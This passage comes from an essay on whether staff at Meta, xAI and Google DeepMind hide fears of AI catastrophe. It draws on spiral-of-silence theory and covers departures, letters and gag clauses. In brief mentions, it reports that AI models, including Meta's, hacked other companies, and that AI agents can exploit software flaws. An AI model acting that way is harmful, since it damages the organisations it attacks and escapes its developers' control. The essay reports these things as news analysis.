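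The company's conduct could also reassure unworried staff. Axios quotes an X post by Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Unworried employees may think their side is winning if they judge by this lobbying, or that it has lost if they judge by the chief scientist's essays.

Researchers could run a better test by asking the person who called the near-term danger "tiny" in 2025, and others who said similar things before the break-in, whether they still believe it and whether they have said so to colleagues since. It would be evidence of persuasion if they had changed their minds, and of silence if they still held the opinion but had stopped mentioning it.

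## Accounts from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Silence among worried staff at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would fit both the hidden-concern and local-majority positions. Openly expressed worry would be harder to reconcile with either, unless the people voicing it had reason to think many colleagues agreed.

### Meta during and after LeCun's time

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was probably the best-known sceptic about AI catastrophe at any large developer. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and in 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that they were "complete B.S." He argued that language models understood the world less well than a house cat, and that being intelligent doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone. He said calling for regulation of superhuman AI was like calling for rules on transatlantic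 jets in 1925.

LeCun also made the dispute a moral one, and a spiral of silence is supposed to need a moral issue. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so an employee who repeated those fears could have seemed to be helping its rivals.

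We know less about how much LeCun's opinions mattered inside the company. A separate product group built most of Meta's Llama models, and its engineers may have cared more about what their own managers thought. Three Meta employees publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024 while LeCun was arguing against it, so employees could voice concern, but we don't know what consequences, if any, they faced.

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set up a new lab and announced that superintelligence was "in sight". This undercut LeCun's main reason for calm, that existing systems were nowhere near intelligent enough to be dangerous. Meta would need a different argument to stay optimistic. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the lab's chief scientist that July, and LeCun left a few months later.

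Zhao signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks", according to the comments in akrolsmir's saved copy of the list. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, signed too and wrote that her team's tests showed AI agents could already find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, also signed.

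The signatures of these three senior people don't establish that Meta's researchers had been worried all along and finally felt able to say so. Zhao had worked alongside LeCun for only a few months, and he came from a company where concern was more common. Hiring him changed who spoke for Meta's scientists, whether or not any existing employee became more willing to speak. Evidence of what Meta's researchers told each other in LeCun's day would have to come from people who worked there before Zhao arrived.

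Zuckerberg was meanwhile sending the opposite message. *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an "AI optimism blitz" that he launched days before the letter came out. In August he published an essay that Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, criticized. According to Fortune (2026), Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could stay in control.

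In September Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A Meta engineer can therefore quote him when arguing to hold back a particular model. She has to contradict him to argue for an industry-wide slowdown, though she can quote the chief scientist's warning about the pace of progress.

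Engineers in Meta's Applied AI unit have described their working conditions as punishing, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*. But they can complain about exhaustion without taking a position on whether the work is dangerous.

### xAI and its founder's warnings

Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. He has put the chance of human extinction as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In March 2023 he joined a call for a moratorium on new language models, and he founded xAI the same month. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that none of the executives who joined the call kept to the moratorium. If employees learned the majority view from their founder's public statements, xAI would be an easy place to say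 that AI might kill everyone.

In February 2026, after a wave of departures from xAI, two former employees anonymously gave The Verge a quite different account for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other said that Musk was trying to make the company's chatbot, Grok, "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as censorship. The first employee also said that many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and the lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reports Musk's reply that safety was everyone's job.

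TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* notes that at least one of the two sources had left before the latest departures, so that person may not have known what the company was like by February. Their complaints were also about a particular product, Grok, which had been used to create more than a million sexualised images, some of them of children. An employee could be appalled by this without thinking that AI threatens humanity, and someone who fears extinction might consider it a distraction. The two accounts are therefore evidence that insiders criticised xAI, but they are little help in judging whether its staff hide fears of a catastrophe.

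Even so, their accounts suggest why employees might not see a founder's worry as the majority view. They watch what he rewards as well as what he says in interviews. Musk explained that xAI had parted with some staff to "improve speed of execution", which shows the remaining staff what he values. And if he treats safety measures as censorship, a researcher who asks for more safety work may seem to want Grok to lecture its users, even if she is thinking about the same catastrophe he warns of.

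Fear of AI can also be a reason to build it faster. Musk has argued that an AI devoted to finding the truth would be safer than the ones his rivals are building. An xAI engineer who accepts this and is very worried about AI can conclude that the company must catch up as quickly as possible. She would work late to ship the next model, as an engineer with no worries would, so her colleagues might not notice her fear.

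Musk's public statements were also inconsistent, so an employee who wanted to agree with him would have had trouble knowing what position to take. In September 2026, he dismissed the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation as a psychological operation and also backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

If xAI did dissolve its safety team, worried employees there may also have lost the colleagues most likely to agree with them. In the model by Gaisbauer and colleagues, a minority can keep voicing its opinion if its members are in close contact with each other, as they are on a safety team. Making safety everyone's job could separate them, leaving one worried person on each team.

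Former employees who spoke under their own names were much more polite than the anonymous sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who had led research and safety, thanked Musk in his farewell post. Norman Mu, who had led a safety team, called working there a great privilege. Another engineer, Vahid Kazemi, complained only that all AI labs were building the same thing and that it was boring.

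The people who left xAI may have had no serious complaints, or they may have kept their complaints private. They had good reasons not to offend Musk or potential investors, because SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, was acquiring xAI and planning to sell shares to the public, and several of those leaving were starting their own companies. Two anonymous critics among more than a dozen departures are too few to show which explanation is right.

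Nobody from xAI had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the day after its release, and none of the departing staff described here warned of extinction. If the company has a core group of very worried employees, they aren't visible from outside. That may be because people who are frightened of AI chose to work elsewhere.

### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

Google's AI researchers have a longer history of public argument about catastrophe. In 2022 the DeepMind scientist Marcus Hutter co-wrote a paper on how advanced AI could come into fatal conflict with humanity. After a headline linked the paper to DeepMind, the company asked the news site Motherboard to remove its name, according to Vice's *DeepMind says it had nothing to do with research paper*. DeepMind said that Hutter had done the work in his university role and had listed the company by mistake, and that its staff held a wide range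 of views. The request could have been an ordinary correction, but Hutter's colleagues might have concluded that they should leave the company's name off anything they wrote about extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He had worked at Google Brain, which was then merging with DeepMind. After The New York Times reported his departure, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. He said he had not left to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also told MIT Technology Review that, at 75, he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

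In 2025 Hinton said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety. He said he would have censored himself anyway, because it doesn't feel right to damage a company you work for. Supporters of the hidden-concern position can reasonably cite him. But he describes loyalty to an employer, which could keep someone quiet even if the entire staff agreed with them. He doesn't describe fear of his colleagues' disapproval, and he was one of the most admired people in his field.

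### What DeepMind staff can say now

General statements of concern are now common at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 its researchers, including the co-founder Shane Legg, published a 145-page safety paper that named human extinction as a possible harm, although according to Fortune (2025) they did not explain how it might happen. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive, said that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", according to Fortune (2026). She declined to give odds, saying only that they were "not zero".

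As DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis was similarly careful. In July 2026 he published an essay saying that AI was advancing faster than society's understanding of its risks. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the essay, criticizes him for avoiding naming those risks. It quotes Nate Soares, who was annoyed that Hassabis mentioned that experts disagreed without explaining that the dispute was over whether the chance of total catastrophe was about 5% or at least 50%. In September Hassabis said that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*.

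Employees can therefore say that AI might cause a catastrophe without contradicting their leaders, and some have gone further than those leaders. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote beneath the July letter that avoiding "catastrophic harms from AGI" would take much better coordination. Neel Nanda, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 while working at DeepMind, separated concern about AI from criticism of the company. He stressed that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, according to The Independent's *OpenAI workers warn that AI could cause ‘human extinction’*.

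Two safety researchers who had left DeepMind publicly warned about AI in September 2026. Josh Engels wrote of a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years. Raj's *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* reports that he had enjoyed his job, and that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and chosen to join METR instead. A day later, Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reports that he had left in July, about two months before he wrote this.

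Both men posted within a week of Coxon's resignation, when far more people were voicing the same fear. The timing fits the theory, since people should find it easier to speak when their side is gaining ground. It also fits the simpler explanation that they posted when the subject was in the news and more people would read a warning. In the passages reporters quoted, neither man said DeepMind had stopped him from speaking while he worked there.

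### Publishing and criticising Google

DeepMind is stricter about research papers than about opinions. In 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about tighter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company blocked some papers that revealed weaknesses in rivals' models, because it did not want to seem hostile. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer". DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

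CSPaper's *What DeepMind’s 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech’s AI Future* adds that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind partly over the loss of academic freedom. These restrictions seem to have been mainly about competition and reputation, so they would have affected a researcher with a new method and no worries about AI as much as a worried one with evidence of a flaw. But because of them, a DeepMind researcher may find it easier to publish her opinion that AI is dangerous than the results that convinced her.

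Criticising Google is riskier still. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned over the company's military work, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, revealed that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. Other British staff then found the same clause in theirs. Liguori said people were "scared of retaliation", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law overrides such clauses when workers disclose crimes, dangers to health and safety, or certain other matters, but it might not protect a researcher who merely thinks Google is behaving badly.

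Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifetime restriction from new employees' contracts but not from existing ones. Two current employees told The Washington Post that the clause kept them from speaking publicly about AI's effects. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that they asked for anonymity because they feared action from the company. Some DeepMind staff were therefore afraid to criticise their employer in public while staff were doing so openly among themselves.

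Alex Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written as turntrout, he describes an internal campaign to stop Google from selling AI to the US military without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Fewer people from all of Google had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by late July, but signing a public letter exposes employees much more than signing an internal petition.

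Turner had no trouble raising his concerns with senior leaders. When he told Dean that he wanted Google to stop supplying the Department of Homeland Security, Dean suggested emailing the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud, according to the full version of *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Later, Hassabis referred Turner's proposal for the military contract to two senior policy staff. Google signed the contract anyway, and Turner resigned. A colleague who saw this might stop objecting because it seems futile, even if she knows that hundreds of people agree with her.

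### Who sets the norm

Musk dominates what outsiders hear from xAI, while Meta's chief executive and chief scientist send their staff conflicting signals. Several leaders at DeepMind have said the risk is real, which makes general concern an acceptable opinion and may explain why so many people there voice it. They therefore have no particular reason to feel defeated, so few of them count as a hard core in Noelle-Neumann's sense. The three Meta employees who backed SB 1047 in 2024 are better candidates.

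Criticizing one's employer appears to be risky at all three companies. Google had its lifetime clause, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement, and xAI's harshest critics would not give their names. It is harder to tell whether people are withholding the view that their company should stop work whatever other companies do. Engels, Chughtai and the Meta signatories all asked for more time or for coordination, and none of them told their former or current colleagues to stop unilaterally. They may not believe that anyone should, and there is no sign that they were hiding such a belief.
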